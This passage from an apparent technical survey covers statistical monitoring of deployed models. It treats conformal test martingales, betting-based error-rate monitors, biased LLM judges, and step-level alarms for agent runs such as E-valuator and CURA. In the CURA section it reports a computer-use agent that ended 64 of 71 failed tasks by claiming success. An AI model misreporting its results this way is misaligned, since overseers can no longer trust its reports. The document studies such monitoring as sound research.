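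Kuang and Xia's own remedy sets the odds from the exact probability that the next score falls in each gap. In the example with nine reference scores, a unit staked on the top gap pays 10 if the first new score lands there, but then only 5.5 if the second does too. This makes the wealth a true martingale and limits false alarms to 5%, averaged over reference sets. The method also handles ties. The table shows how many scores each method needed after a change to detect it in 80% of simulated streams. The simulations used 1,000 reference scores from a normal distribution.

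| Change | Updated pool | Fixed reference with charge | Fixed reference with exact odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation, immediately | 37 | 30 | 24 |
| 2 standard deviations, after about 200 healthy scores | 38 | 34 | 27 |
| 2 standard deviations, after about 600 | 61 | 55 | 43 |
| 2 standard deviations, after about 4,000 | 167 | 147 | 113 |

The advantage was larger with tiny reference sets. On corrupted images with 20 reference scores, the exact odds reached 80% detection after 28 images and the updated pool after 176. The conditional version did not reach that level within 5,000 images because its penalty was too large.

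Contamination is also a problem here, though a milder one, because the odds depend on where earlier stream scores fell. If the change comes at the start of the stream, the expected payoff at the $t$-th new score shrinks in proportion to $(n+1)/(n+t)$, where $n$ is the number of reference scores. With 1,000 reference scores, it halves after about 1,000 new ones.

Kuang and Xia also prove that no cleverer bet can fully overcome a small reference set. An endless stream eventually reveals the new distribution exactly, but it adds nothing to what the operator knows about the old one. For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by $\mu$ standard deviations, any monitor that keeps its false-alarm limit $\alpha$ for every possible distribution detects the shift with probability at most

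$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{n}\,|\mu| - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With 100 reference scores and a shift of 0.1, the ceiling is 26%, however long the monitor runs. With 1,000 it is about 94%. Collecting more healthy scores before deployment therefore buys something that longer monitoring can't.

A second theorem shows why Shaer and colleagues needed the exception for unlucky reference sets. A monitor that kept the 5% limit for every reference set and every distribution would have at most a 5% chance of detecting any given change. This is because any reference set could, by extreme bad luck, have come from a distribution almost identical to the stream's.

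### Changes that come late

All three methods in the table detect a change more slowly when it follows a long healthy period, mainly because the bettor loses money during that period. Shaer and colleagues reduce these losses by placing no bet when $\eta_t$ is below a threshold, typically 0.1. A higher threshold reduces losses before the change further but delays the response to it, and the best setting depends on when the change will come.

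Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, remove this setting. They divide the initial unit of money among infinitely many accounts, one for each possible starting time. Each account holds its money until its starting time, then bets without using scores from before that time, so an account that starts right after the change has lost nothing. Because the accounts share one unit of money, their total is still a valid test supermartingale whenever the reference distribution is within the error band.

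The drawback is that late accounts start with little money. The first account receives about 37% of the money, and the one that starts after 4,000 scores receives about 2.5 millionths. To raise an alarm by itself, the first must multiply its money by about 54 and the later one by about 8 million. The natural logarithms of these factors are 4.0 and 15.9, so on a logarithmic scale the evidence required grows about fourfold as the healthy period grows from nothing to 4,000 scores.

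In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, the conditional version's median detection delay grew from 24 scores when the change was immediate to 216 when it came after 4,000 healthy scores. In the later case, the new method detected 90% of changes within 72 scores, while the conditional version needed 245. On corrupted images, with 1,000 reference scores and 8,000 clean images before the change, the median delay was 51 for the new method and 245 for the conditional version. The comparison did not include Kuang and Xia's method, so it is unclear whether that method or the new one is faster.

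Liu and colleagues prove that any monitor with a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm has a detection delay that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change, even when the distributions before and after the change are known. Avoiding this growth requires a different guarantee, such as a limit on the average run length.

### Why the bettor must ignore the raw scores

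Conformal test martingales can grow despite an earlier finding that, if the null hypothesis allows any constant error rate, no single bet on the next answer is both fair at every rate and able to make money. Ramdas, Ruf, Larsson and Koolen proved more generally in 2022 that, for yes/no data, a process that is a test supermartingale under every exchangeable distribution can never increase. Their result does not apply to conformal test martingales, which are martingales only relative to a smaller filtration that records the p-values but not the scores.

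A stream with no reference set shows the difference. The first p-value is the random number $u_1$. The second is below 0.5 if the second score is higher than the first, and above 0.5 otherwise. To someone who sees only p-values, these two cases are equally likely. Suppose the first score was at the 1st percentile of the healthy distribution. The second will be higher 99% of the time, so a bet with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ has an expected factor of 1.41 and isn't fair relative to the raw scores.

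This does not affect the alarm, because whether the wealth ever reaches 20 depends only on the p-values. The chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5% whatever else the operator looks at. But the wealth may no longer be an e-value if the operator uses the raw scores to decide when to stop. For example, if the operator stops after one score when it lies in the upper half of the healthy distribution, and after two otherwise, the expected wealth is 1.10, above the limit of 1. An operator who wants to pass the wealth to a procedure that needs e-values, such as e-BH, must therefore choose the stopping time from the p-values alone.

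Ramdas, Ruf, Larsson and Koolen also used universal inference to construct an e-process for yes/no data that remains valid when the stopping rule uses the raw data. *Conformal testing* (2022) ran this e-process on simulated sequences of 10,000 observations, each dependent on the one before. Its final value was about $10^{90}$ in the harder case and $10^{1660}$ in the easier one, so a test can avoid martingales without losing much power. Shaer and colleagues consider the e-process less suitable for general numerical scores.

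### Harmless changes and harmful ones

Exchangeability fails whenever the distribution of scores changes, whether or not the change is harmful. If a company's new customers ask longer questions and the model answers them just as well, a conformal test martingale may still raise an alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, made this objection and added that such tests can miss harmful changes. They simulated changes in the mix of classes that a classifier sees. When the change came at the very start, the martingales did not grow, because the changed observations were exchangeable with each other. When it came early in deployment, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs, even though it cut accuracy by more than 10%. A reference set collected before deployment would help in the first case.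 Podkopaev and Ramdas preferred to test the model's error rate itself, which requires labels.

A martingale can also miss a change because of the bet it uses. Bets on the average p-value detect scores that move up or down, but a classifier's scores may instead become more extreme in both directions. Kuang and Xia tested this by widening a normal distribution by half without moving its centre. After 1,000 scores, the standard and conditional martingales had detected almost none of these changes, while a bet on the distance from the middle rank had detected nearly all of them. Splitting the money equally between the two kinds of bet keeps at least half the wealth that the better one would have produced alone.

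Leong's main experiment shows that detecting a change may reveal little about harm. It used a simpler monitor, which compares the distribution of scores in a sliding window with that of a reference sample. The monitor detected 86.8% of the constructed changes, after about 40 prompts on average with a window of 100. But the changed streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts and the reference sample of benign ones, so even a classifier that correctly flagged every harmful prompt would have triggered the alarm.

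Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, answer the objection by changing the null hypothesis. Their *weighted* conformal test martingales allow for a change in the inputs as long as the model's errors on each kind of input stay the same. The p-value becomes a weighted share of the pool,

$$p = \sum_i w_i\big[\mathbf{1}\{S_i > S_{\text{new}}\} + u\,\mathbf{1}\{S_i = S_{\text{new}}\}\big],$$

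where the weights add up to 1 and are larger for inputs that have become more common.

For example, suppose a reference set contains 800 coding questions and 200 legal ones, and the score is the size of the model's error. 10% of the coding scores and 40% of the legal ones are higher than a new score. The new score's ordinary p-value is (80 + 80)/1,000 = 0.16, and a bet with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ increases the wealth by 25%. If half of live traffic is now legal questions, the weighted p-value is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.25$, and the same bet leaves the wealth unchanged. The ordinary martingale's wealth would grow because of the new mix of questions alone.

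WATCH combines two martingales. An ordinary one looks only at the inputs and tells the system when to start reweighting. The weighted one looks at the model's errors and raises the alarm. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. They simulated three changes, each with 20 random seeds:

- The patients become somewhat younger. The input martingale starts the reweighting, and WATCH raises no alarm.
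- The patients become much older than any group the model was trained on. Reweighting can't compensate because the reference set has too few similar patients, and WATCH raises an alarm.
- A new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children. WATCH raises an alarm although the input martingale has detected nothing, which points to a change in the disease rather than in the patients.

Sorting alarms by cause may be as useful to an operator as reducing their number, since different causes call for different repairs. It has two requirements that deployed language models often fail to meet. The errors must be observable, which again requires labels, and the weights must be accurate, because the null hypothesis now includes the claim that they are. If the weights are wrong, an alarm may reflect them instead of the model. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their published theory because it lacked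 an assumption. They report that this doesn't affect the practical claims.

Leong's results give some reason to doubt that the weights will be accurate for language models. The study estimated similar weights from the classifiers' internal representations of prompts to correct prediction sets after an alarm. For three of the four classifiers, the method failed without warning. The representations had so many dimensions that old and new prompts were perfectly separable, and every reference prompt received the same minimum weight. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions helped. On one type of change, it raised the share of prediction sets that contained the true label by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. An operator using weighted martingales on such data should first check that the weights differ between prompts.

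## Testing whether a deployed model's error rate has risen

An operator who can grade at least some answers can test the error rate directly instead of testing whether the data have changed. The null hypothesis is that each answer's expected loss, given everything before it, is at most a tolerated level $\varepsilon$. The loss $z_t$ is a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or a severity score. Unlike exchangeability, this null hypothesis remains true when the questions change but the model answers them just as well.

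### Betting on the next loss

The bettor's wealth after $t$ graded answers is

$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1 + \lambda_i(z_i - \varepsilon)\big).$$

This is the earlier bet on severity scores, with the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in place of the mean. The bettor again sets each stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing the loss, and keeps it between 0 and $1/\varepsilon$ because a negative stake would be a bet on fewer errors and a stake above $1/\varepsilon$ could make the wealth negative. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a stake of 2, a loss of 1 multiplies the wealth by 2.8, a loss of 0.5 by 1.8 and a loss of 0 by 0.8.

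One line proves that the wealth is a test supermartingale under the null hypothesis:

$$E[W_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = W_{t-1}\big(1 + \lambda_t(E[z_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] - \varepsilon)\big) \le W_{t-1}.$$

Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The losses need not be independent or share a distribution, so this limit holds even if the error rate varies, as long as it stays below $\varepsilon$.

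This null hypothesis is stricter than a limit on the average error rate because it applies to each turn "given everything that came before". Suppose an assistant errs on 2% of turns after a correct answer but on 30% of turns after an error, because it builds on its own mistakes. Its overall error rate is about 2.8%, well below the 5% tolerance. But a bettor who stakes money only on turns that follow an error has a favourable bet and can reach a wealth of 20 within roughly 330 turns. The resulting alarm is correct under the conditional null hypothesis, though an operator who cares only about the average would consider it false.

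### From the average so far to the next answer

Podkopaev and Ramdas objected that conformal test martingales react to harmless changes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, they instead test the null hypothesis that the model's expected loss on live data exceeds its expected loss on the original data by no more than a chosen tolerance. If the live distribution keeps drifting, they replace the live expected loss with the running average of the expected losses so far, and assume that the observations are independent.

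The monitor computes an upper confidence bound for the original loss from held-out data and a lower confidence sequence for the live loss. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. In experiments on corrupted images of handwritten digits, only one corruption, moving the digit within the image, consistently triggered alarms, though it looks fairly harmless to a person. In a second experiment, the monitor tracked how often a classifier's set of candidate labels omitted the right one. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the heaviest was consistently harmful.

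A running average responds slowly to a rise in errors after a long period of good performance. Suppose a model errs on 2% of its first 9,000 answers and on 20% after that. The running average passes 5% only after another 1,800 answers. Until then the null hypothesis is still true, so even a perfect monitor should not raise an alarm.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the conditional null hypothesis instead, using the product of bets above. In the example, this hypothesis becomes false with the first answer after the rise. How soon the monitor notices depends on the stake, which they set to

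$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\ \min\left\{\frac{\hat\mu - \varepsilon}{\hat\sigma^2 + (\hat\mu - \varepsilon)^2},\ \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\right\}\right\},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of earlier losses. With a tolerance of 10% and an observed error rate of 20%, the stake is 0.59. At that stake, the wealth needs about 63 answers to reach 10, compared with 52 for the best possible bet.

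If $\hat\mu$ covers the whole history, this bettor typically stakes nothing until the running average passes the tolerance, which brings back the delay of 1,800 answers. Timans and colleagues therefore also use a sliding window, in some experiments of only 50 observations. A short window reacts quickly, but it also makes the bettor bet on chance clusters of errors while the model is healthy, and those bets lose money on average. The false-alarm guarantee still holds when the window sets the stake, because the stake depends only on the past. Dropping old factors from the wealth itself would void the guarantee, as resetting the wealth can.

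Timans and colleagues tested the method on three streams, with both the tolerance and the false-alarm limit at 10%:

- An outlier detector for photographs received a growing share of images from another data set.
- A classifier of satellite images, trained on data from 2002 to 2012, received images from the following five years.
- A model of naval gas turbines received about 12,000 readings as the equipment wore out.

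The betting monitor was the fastest method that kept false alarms within the limit. Comparing the running average directly with the tolerance was often faster but raised too many false alarms. This result is little evidence about Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, because that monitor adds a margin for uncertainty.

### Paying for an uncertain baseline

If a contract fixes the tolerated error rate at 5%, the operator can bet against that number directly. To test whether the error rate has *risen*, the operator needs a baseline, and a baseline estimated from data may be too low by chance. Bets against it would then be favourable even if the model had not changed.

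Podkopaev and Ramdas account for uncertainty in both error rates by dividing the allowed false-alarm probability between an upper bound on the original error rate and a lower bound on the live one. If the total is 5%, each bound may fail with probability 2.5%. A false alarm requires at least one bound to fail, so the union bound limits its probability to 5%. Uncertainty in the baseline also makes the monitor less sensitive. In one simulation with 1,000 held-out observations, the upper bound on the original error rate was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor could therefore raise an alarm only when the lower bound on the live error rate exceeded the measured baseline by about 7.5 points.

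*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) applies the same split to a betting monitor for a federated retrieval system. Each node retrieves documents relevant to a question from its own private collection and uses a shared language model to score a fixed list of candidate answers. A central hub averages the scores and returns every candidate whose average passes a threshold. A *miss* is a returned set that omits the right answer.

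Before deployment, the operator computes an *allowance* $b$, an upper bound on the healthy miss rate that has at most a 0.025 probability of being wrong. The monitor then bets that the miss rate exceeds $b$ and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches $1/0.025 = 40$. This threshold adds at most another 0.025 to the probability of a false alarm, for a total limit of 5%. A threshold of 20 would raise that limit to 7.5%. Reaching 40 takes only about 23% more evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, than reaching 20.

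The gap between the allowance and the true rate can matter more. In one of Dubey and Huo's experiments, 100 calibration questions and a target miss rate of 10% gave an allowance of 17.5%. If the miss rate rose from 9% to 15%, it would still be below the allowance, so the monitor would not be expected to raise an alarm. With 1,000 calibration questions, the same formula would give an allowance of about 12.2%.

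### Results on Qwen2.5 and MMLU-Pro

Dubey and Huo tested the monitor with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. They computed the model's scores once and replayed them as simulated streams. After 500 questions, each stream switched to a single subject. They used a separate audit to determine whether the miss rate on that subject exceeded the allowance.

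| Streams | Number | Alarms within 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate above the allowance | 210 | 210 |
| Miss rate within the allowance | 192 | 0 |
| No change of subject | 30 | 0 |
| Audit inconclusive | 18 | 0 |

By question 1,500, the monitor had detected 86% of the harmful changes. In a further check, using 150 philosophy questions that the first experiment had not used, it raised an alarm on all 30 streams that switched to philosophy, half of them within 149 questions of the switch. It raised no alarms on 30 unchanged streams.

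The perfect separation is limited evidence because each subject was represented by only 30 questions per split, which the streams repeated. The answer sets were also too large to be of much use, containing an average of 8.63 of the 10 options when nothing had changed. The absence of false alarms is weak evidence about the 5% limit, because the bettor stakes almost nothing when the miss rate is far below the allowance. In a related experiment with a miss rate near 9% and an allowance of 17.5%, the bettor staked money on only about one question in a thousand.

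In a harder test, the miss rate in 2,000 simulated streams was exactly at a known allowance. Dubey and Huo's betting monitor raised false alarms on 2.1% of these streams, against a limit of 5%. Another simulation changed the scores without changing any misses. The monitor raised alarms on 0.3% of these streams, while a conformal test martingale did so on 14% to 97%, depending on the change. The martingale is designed to detect changes in the scores, so its alarms are expected. When the miss rate rose only slightly, from 10% to 12.3%, the betting monitor detected 60% of the changes, while classical change detectors that were given the new rate in advance detected more than 90%.

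### Keeping the guarantee when the model is replaced

Operators need a new allowance each time they replace a model, document collection or threshold. The chances of a wrong allowance add up as those of false alarms do, so Dubey and Huo divide one calibration budget among all attempts, including discarded ones. If the number of attempts has no limit, later attempts get smaller shares, as in alpha-spending. The wealth carries over through every replacement.

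The operator must choose the new model before collecting fresh calibration questions for it. In a simulation with 100 candidate systems and a target miss rate of 10%, choosing the best candidate and calibrating it on the same data gave a miss rate of 15.9%. Keeping the old model's calibration is also unsafe. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter one, the miss rate was 8.9% with fresh calibration and 15.4% with a threshold calibrated on the old model.

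### Testing whether stated confidence is still accurate

Because the proof works one answer at a time, the tolerance can also vary between answers, as long as the operator fixes it before seeing the outcome. The operator can therefore test a model's *calibration*, the match between its stated confidence and its accuracy. The tolerated chance of an error is 10% when the stated confidence is 90%, and 40% when it is 60%. With a stake of 1, an error at 90% confidence multiplies the wealth by 1.9, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.9. At 60% confidence, the factors are 1.6 and 0.6. All these bets are fair if the stated confidence is accurate, and favourable if the model is overconfident. A run of harder questions does not make the bets favourable if the model's stated confidence falls as much as its accuracy.

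For forecasts of a numerical quantity, the monitor can compute the *probability integral transform*, which is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the actual one. If each forecast is the correct continuous distribution given the past, these probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The bets used on conformal p-values therefore work here too, and can reveal forecasts that are too high, too low, too narrow or too wide.

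### Certifying a threshold before using it

An operator may also want to know which thresholds make a model's answers safe enough to release. Timans and colleagues run a separate betting process for each candidate threshold and remove the candidate when the process's wealth reaches the alarm level. Until then, they treat the threshold as safe. The false-alarm limit applies to each threshold separately, so it gives no guarantee for an operator who keeps switching between the remaining thresholds.

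Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, presume that a threshold for releasing answers is unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise. Their example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and citations. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the answers released at that threshold would fail more often than allowed. If $\alpha$ is the allowed failure rate, each answer that would be released multiplies the threshold's wealth by $1+\lambda\alpha$ if it passes the check and by $1-\lambda(1-\alpha)$ if it fails. Answers that would be withheld leave the wealth unchanged. The system uses the most permissive threshold with enough evidence of safety, and releases nothing until one qualifies.

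All the betting processes belong to one deployment, so the method divides a single error probability among them. With 15 thresholds and an error probability of 5%, the first certification requires a wealth of about 493. Under Khosravi and Huo's rule for setting stakes, a threshold that releases every answer needs about 2,240 answers with no failures to reach that level when $\alpha$ is 5%. At the largest stake the rule permits, 239 such answers would be enough. The rule's cautious stakes can therefore cause a long delay before certification in a small deployment.

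The theorem bounds the share of released answers that fail by 5% plus a margin that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of released answers, with a further term if the model drifts, so the share can exceed 5% at times. It also assumes that a more permissive threshold never has a lower failure rate. Khosravi and Huo report that, of the ten methods they compared, only theirs met their validity criterion and still released answers in every setting, including five in which the model continued to train during deployment.

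### Late and missing labels

All these monitors need losses, and the way an operator obtains them can invalidate the guarantee. If users report errors within a day but correct answers are confirmed only after a week, the first labels to arrive will all mark errors. With the earlier bet that triples the wealth after each error, three reports will then trigger a false alarm, however good the model is.

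Dubey and Huo prove that a monitor may process labels in order of arrival if the delays are independent of the outcomes. Their proof covers a single fixed configuration whose misses are independent given the calibration data. If labels that report errors arrive sooner than labels that confirm correct answers, the operator can process the answers in their original order and wait for each label. The guarantee then holds regardless of the delays, but one late label delays the processing of every later answer.

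Grading only some of the answers is safe if the operator chooses them without regard to their outcomes or to anything that predicts errors. Suppose 10% of answers look suspicious and have an error rate of 23%, while the others have an error rate of 3%, so the overall rate is 5%. If reviewers grade equal numbers from both groups, they will find errors in 13% of the graded answers, and the monitor will eventually raise a false alarm about a model that meets a 5% tolerance.

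To correct for this, the operator can divide each graded loss by the probability that reviewers would grade that answer, and count ungraded answers as zero. The weighted losses then have the correct expected value. They can exceed 1, but the permitted range of stakes stays the same because the wealth factor is lowest when the loss is 0. They also vary more, so detection takes longer than it would if reviewers graded every answer.

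### What a biased judge does to the guarantee

Many operators use a second language model as a judge because human grading is slow and expensive. The false-alarm guarantee then applies to the judge's verdicts. Khosravi and Huo say that their guarantee covers only what the automatic check measures, and that harms it doesn't measure need other safeguards.

Suppose a judge catches 80% of errors but also flags 5% of correct answers. If the model errs on 2% of questions, the judge flags $0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 6.5\%$ of its answers. A monitor with a 5% tolerance will eventually raise a false alarm, after roughly 1,400 answers if it uses the best bet. A lenient judge can instead hide a high error rate. If it catches half of all errors and never flags a correct answer, a model that errs on 9% of questions appears to err on 4.5%, so the monitor gets no evidence that the error rate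 exceeds the tolerance.

An operator who knows the judge's error rates can adjust the tolerance to account for them. The strict judge would flag 8.75% of answers from a model with a true error rate of 5%, so the monitor should test whether the flag rate exceeds 8.75%. In practice, the operator has to estimate the judge's error rates from human labels and use upper bounds on both the share of errors it catches and the share of correct answers it flags. The calibration budget has to cover the chance that either bound is wrong.

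This adjustment works only while the judge's error rates stay within those bounds. If an update makes the judge flag 8% of correct answers instead of 5%, it will flag 9.4% of the healthy model's answers, which is enough to cause a false alarm. A false alarm can also happen without an update if the judge is stricter about long answers and users start requesting more of them.

Another approach is to keep collecting a few human labels and use them to correct the judge in every batch. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a Python package, describes a method of this kind called prediction-powered risk monitoring. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate for a batch is

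$$\text{human rate} + \big(\text{judge's rate on ungraded answers} - \text{judge's rate on graded answers}\big).$$

For example, if people find errors in 8% of 50 randomly chosen answers, and the judge flags 6% of the same 50 and 10% of the other 2,000, the estimate is $8 + (10 - 6) = 12\%$. A judge that flags 5 percentage points too many answers in both groups leaves the estimate unchanged. Less regular judge errors make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

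The full method multiplies the difference in brackets by a weight that reflects how informative the judge has been. The monitor must calculate this weight from earlier batches. Estimates can fall below 0 or above 1, so the method rescales them before testing. With a maximum weight of 1, the estimates can range from −1 to 2, and the rescaling divides every deviation by three.

Like Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, GLIDE's tests the average over all batches, so it reacts slowly after a long stable period. The documentation suggests averaging only recent batches to make the monitor more sensitive. But its confidence sequence covers the average since monitoring began, so a moving average would need a new confidence sequence.

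## Watching one agent run step by step

An operator who monitors an agent while it works can stop a failing run before it wastes more computation or does damage. The null hypothesis is "this run will succeed". A false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded, and the false-alarm rate is the share of such runs that the monitor stops. Because the monitor checks after every step, any limit on this rate must cover the whole run, however many steps it takes.

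Many such monitors start from a *verifier*, a second model that scores the run so far after each step. It may be a language model that estimates the probability of success, or a process-reward model trained to judge individual reasoning steps. Stopping a run when its estimated probability of success falls below α doesn't limit the false alarm rate to α, even if the estimates are accurate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2026) gives an example in which the verifier reports 0.5% for 99% of runs and 50% for the rest, and is right about both groups. Stopping every run below 1% would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the first group rarely succeeds but is much larger.

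### The ratio behind E-valuator

E-valuator asks how much more typical the scores so far are of failed runs than of successful ones:

$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\dots,S_t)}.$$

Here $S_1,\dots,S_t$ are the verifier's scores, $p_0$ is their density among failed runs, and $p_1$ is their density among successful runs. If both densities were known, $M_t$ would be a test martingale on successful runs. By Ville's inequality, stopping a run when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$ would then stop at most a fraction $\alpha$ of successful runs.

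In practice, the operator has to estimate the ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step $t$, E-valuator fits a classifier that predicts the probability of success, $\hat g_t$, from the scores so far. If $\hat\pi$ is the overall share of successful runs, Bayes' rule gives

$$\hat M_t = \frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and the classifier gives the current run a 40% chance of success. The ratio is $(0.6/0.4) \times (0.8/0.2) = 6$, which is below the threshold of 10 for $\alpha = 0.1$. The alarm would sound once the estimate fell to about 29%. For an agent that succeeds on only 30% of tasks, the estimate would have to fall to about 4%.

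An estimated ratio is generally not a martingale, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees that a threshold of $1/\alpha$ keeps the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore also offer a calibrated threshold. They take successful runs that the classifier has not seen and record the highest $\hat M_t$ in each. A run triggers an alarm exactly when this value exceeds the threshold, so each run reduces to one number and the threshold can be chosen as it is for a single verdict.

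With 200 successful calibration runs, for example, the operator would set the threshold at the 13th-highest maximum, which 12 of the runs (6%) exceed. This gives at least 95% confidence that the monitor will stop no more than 10% of future successful runs, if they come from the same distribution. A threshold with this guarantee requires at least 29 successful runs; with fewer, the monitor never raises an alarm.

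This proof works for any score, including the verifier's latest score, and doesn't use Ville's inequality. The density ratio affects only how many failures the monitor catches and how soon. Calibrating the threshold doesn't make $\hat M_t$ an e-value.

### Six datasets and three agents

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three of general or medical questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call software tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. The team calibrated E-valuator on 20% of the runs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

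The calibrated version kept the average false-alarm rate within the limit on all six datasets. A variant of Ville's threshold, which uses a random lower threshold at the last step to catch more failures, exceeded the limit on four. The results for HotpotQA at $\alpha = 0.4$ show the trade-off:

| Alarm rule | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's probability falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
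| Density ratio, randomised Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Density ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's latest score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

Few operators would accept a limit of 40%. The last two rows are also harder to compare than they look, because the latest-score rule raised less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed. Tied scores are a likely reason, since they make a calibrated threshold more conservative. The verifier on HotpotQA was a language model that wrote its probability as text, and such models tend to repeat a few round numbers. Breaking ties at random would probably have let this rule catch more failures.

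Ties probably don't explain all of E-valuator's advantage, since it also did better on MATH, where the verifier gave finely graded scores. At $\alpha = 0.3$, it detected failing runs on MATH after 5.5 steps on average, while the other rules took at least 6.8. Many of its alarms came right after the first step, so much of the evidence was available early.

Stopping runs early with E-valuator could reduce token use on MATH by 16%, but the agent's accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. This tradeoff makes sense only if the operator has a good use for the saved tokens, such as trying the same problems again.

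### Is the latest score enough?

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, argue that the density ratio is often unnecessary. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold. They choose the threshold with either conformal risk control or an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate. With the confidence bound, the monitor is nearly the same as the latest-score rule in the last row of the table.

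| Monitor | Limit on the false-alarm rate per run | Past runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator at $1/\alpha$ | α, if the density ratio is exact | Successful and failed |
| E-valuator, calibrated | α, for at least $1-\delta$ of calibration sets | Successful and failed |
| Latest score, confidence bound | α, for at least $1-\delta$ of calibration sets | Successful |
| Latest score, conformal risk control | α, on average over calibration sets | Successful |

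The two middle rows give the same guarantee, so sequential testing doesn't make E-valuator's calibrated alarm any safer. E-valuator's version at $1/\alpha$ has the strongest theoretical guarantee, but when Schirmer and colleagues monitored Mistral-7B on MATH, it stopped too many successful runs at limits of 5% and 10%.

On MATH, the calibrated E-valuator and the confidence-bound monitor caught similar shares of failures. E-valuator caught more on a set of conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, while the simple monitors caught more on FineHarm, a data set of single harmful and harmless exchanges. The simple monitors raised alarms earlier on all three data sets, and on MATH they did so about halfway through a failed answer.

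That last result needs some caution because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end of a run will look slower, even if it is just as fast on the others.

The two studies still disagree about MATH, possibly because they used different verifiers. Sadhuka and colleagues used an older process-reward model that separated successful from failed runs only moderately well. Schirmer and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. A good verifier reads the whole run so far before giving each score, so its latest score may already include most of the useful information in the earlier ones. Earlier scores should help more when the verifier is noisier. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

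The choice of signal mattered more than the choice of monitor. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the process-reward model with the agent's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, the share of failures caught at a 30% limit fell from over 90% to about 50%. An operator with a good verifier should therefore probably start with the simple threshold, which needs no failed runs or classifiers. E-valuator is the better choice if it catches clearly more failures on held-out runs.

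Either method can instead limit the share of failures that the monitor misses. Schirmer and colleagues present this as an advantage over E-valuator, but Sadhuka and colleagues note that E-valuator can do it too if the two hypotheses are swapped. The operator then has no limit on false alarms.

### Alarms for agents that use a computer

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. The agent succeeded on 290 of 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and failed on the other 71. In 64 of the failures, it ended by claiming success, so its own reports gave little warning.

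CURA uses no verifier. It combines six signals from each step, including the number of tokens the agent wrote, phrases such as "going in circles", and how much the next screen differed from what is normal in successful runs. A CUSUM adds up the combined signal, and Learn-then-Test sets the alarm threshold using successful runs. Kumar and colleagues compared CURA with two simpler alarms, a CUSUM of tokens alone and a fixed limit on the number of steps. Each cell gives the share of successful runs stopped, then the share of failures caught.

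| False-alarm limit | CURA | Tokens alone | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9%, 24% | 2.8%, 27% | 2.8%, 18% |
| 10% | 5.6%, 41% | 6.9%, 34% | 6.9%, 34% |
| 20% | 14.0%, 56% | 15.9%, 38% | 14.5%, 47% |

The CURA figures are averages over 200 random splits with separate test runs. The simpler alarms were tested on the same runs used to set their thresholds, which probably makes their results look slightly better than they should. Even so, CURA's advantage at the 10% limit is only about five more failures caught out of 71. Failed runs were much longer than successful ones, so stopping any run after 40 steps was a fairly good rule. CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications but none of the five failures on document and media-player tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently with a wrong result.

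Kumar and colleagues also tried a betting version, which multiplies together bets on each step's conformal p-value and raises an alarm when the product reaches $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its measured false-alarm rate, the share of successful runs it stopped, was 0.097, compared with 0.066 for the CUSUM on the same data. It raised alarms earlier than the CUSUM but on fewer failures.

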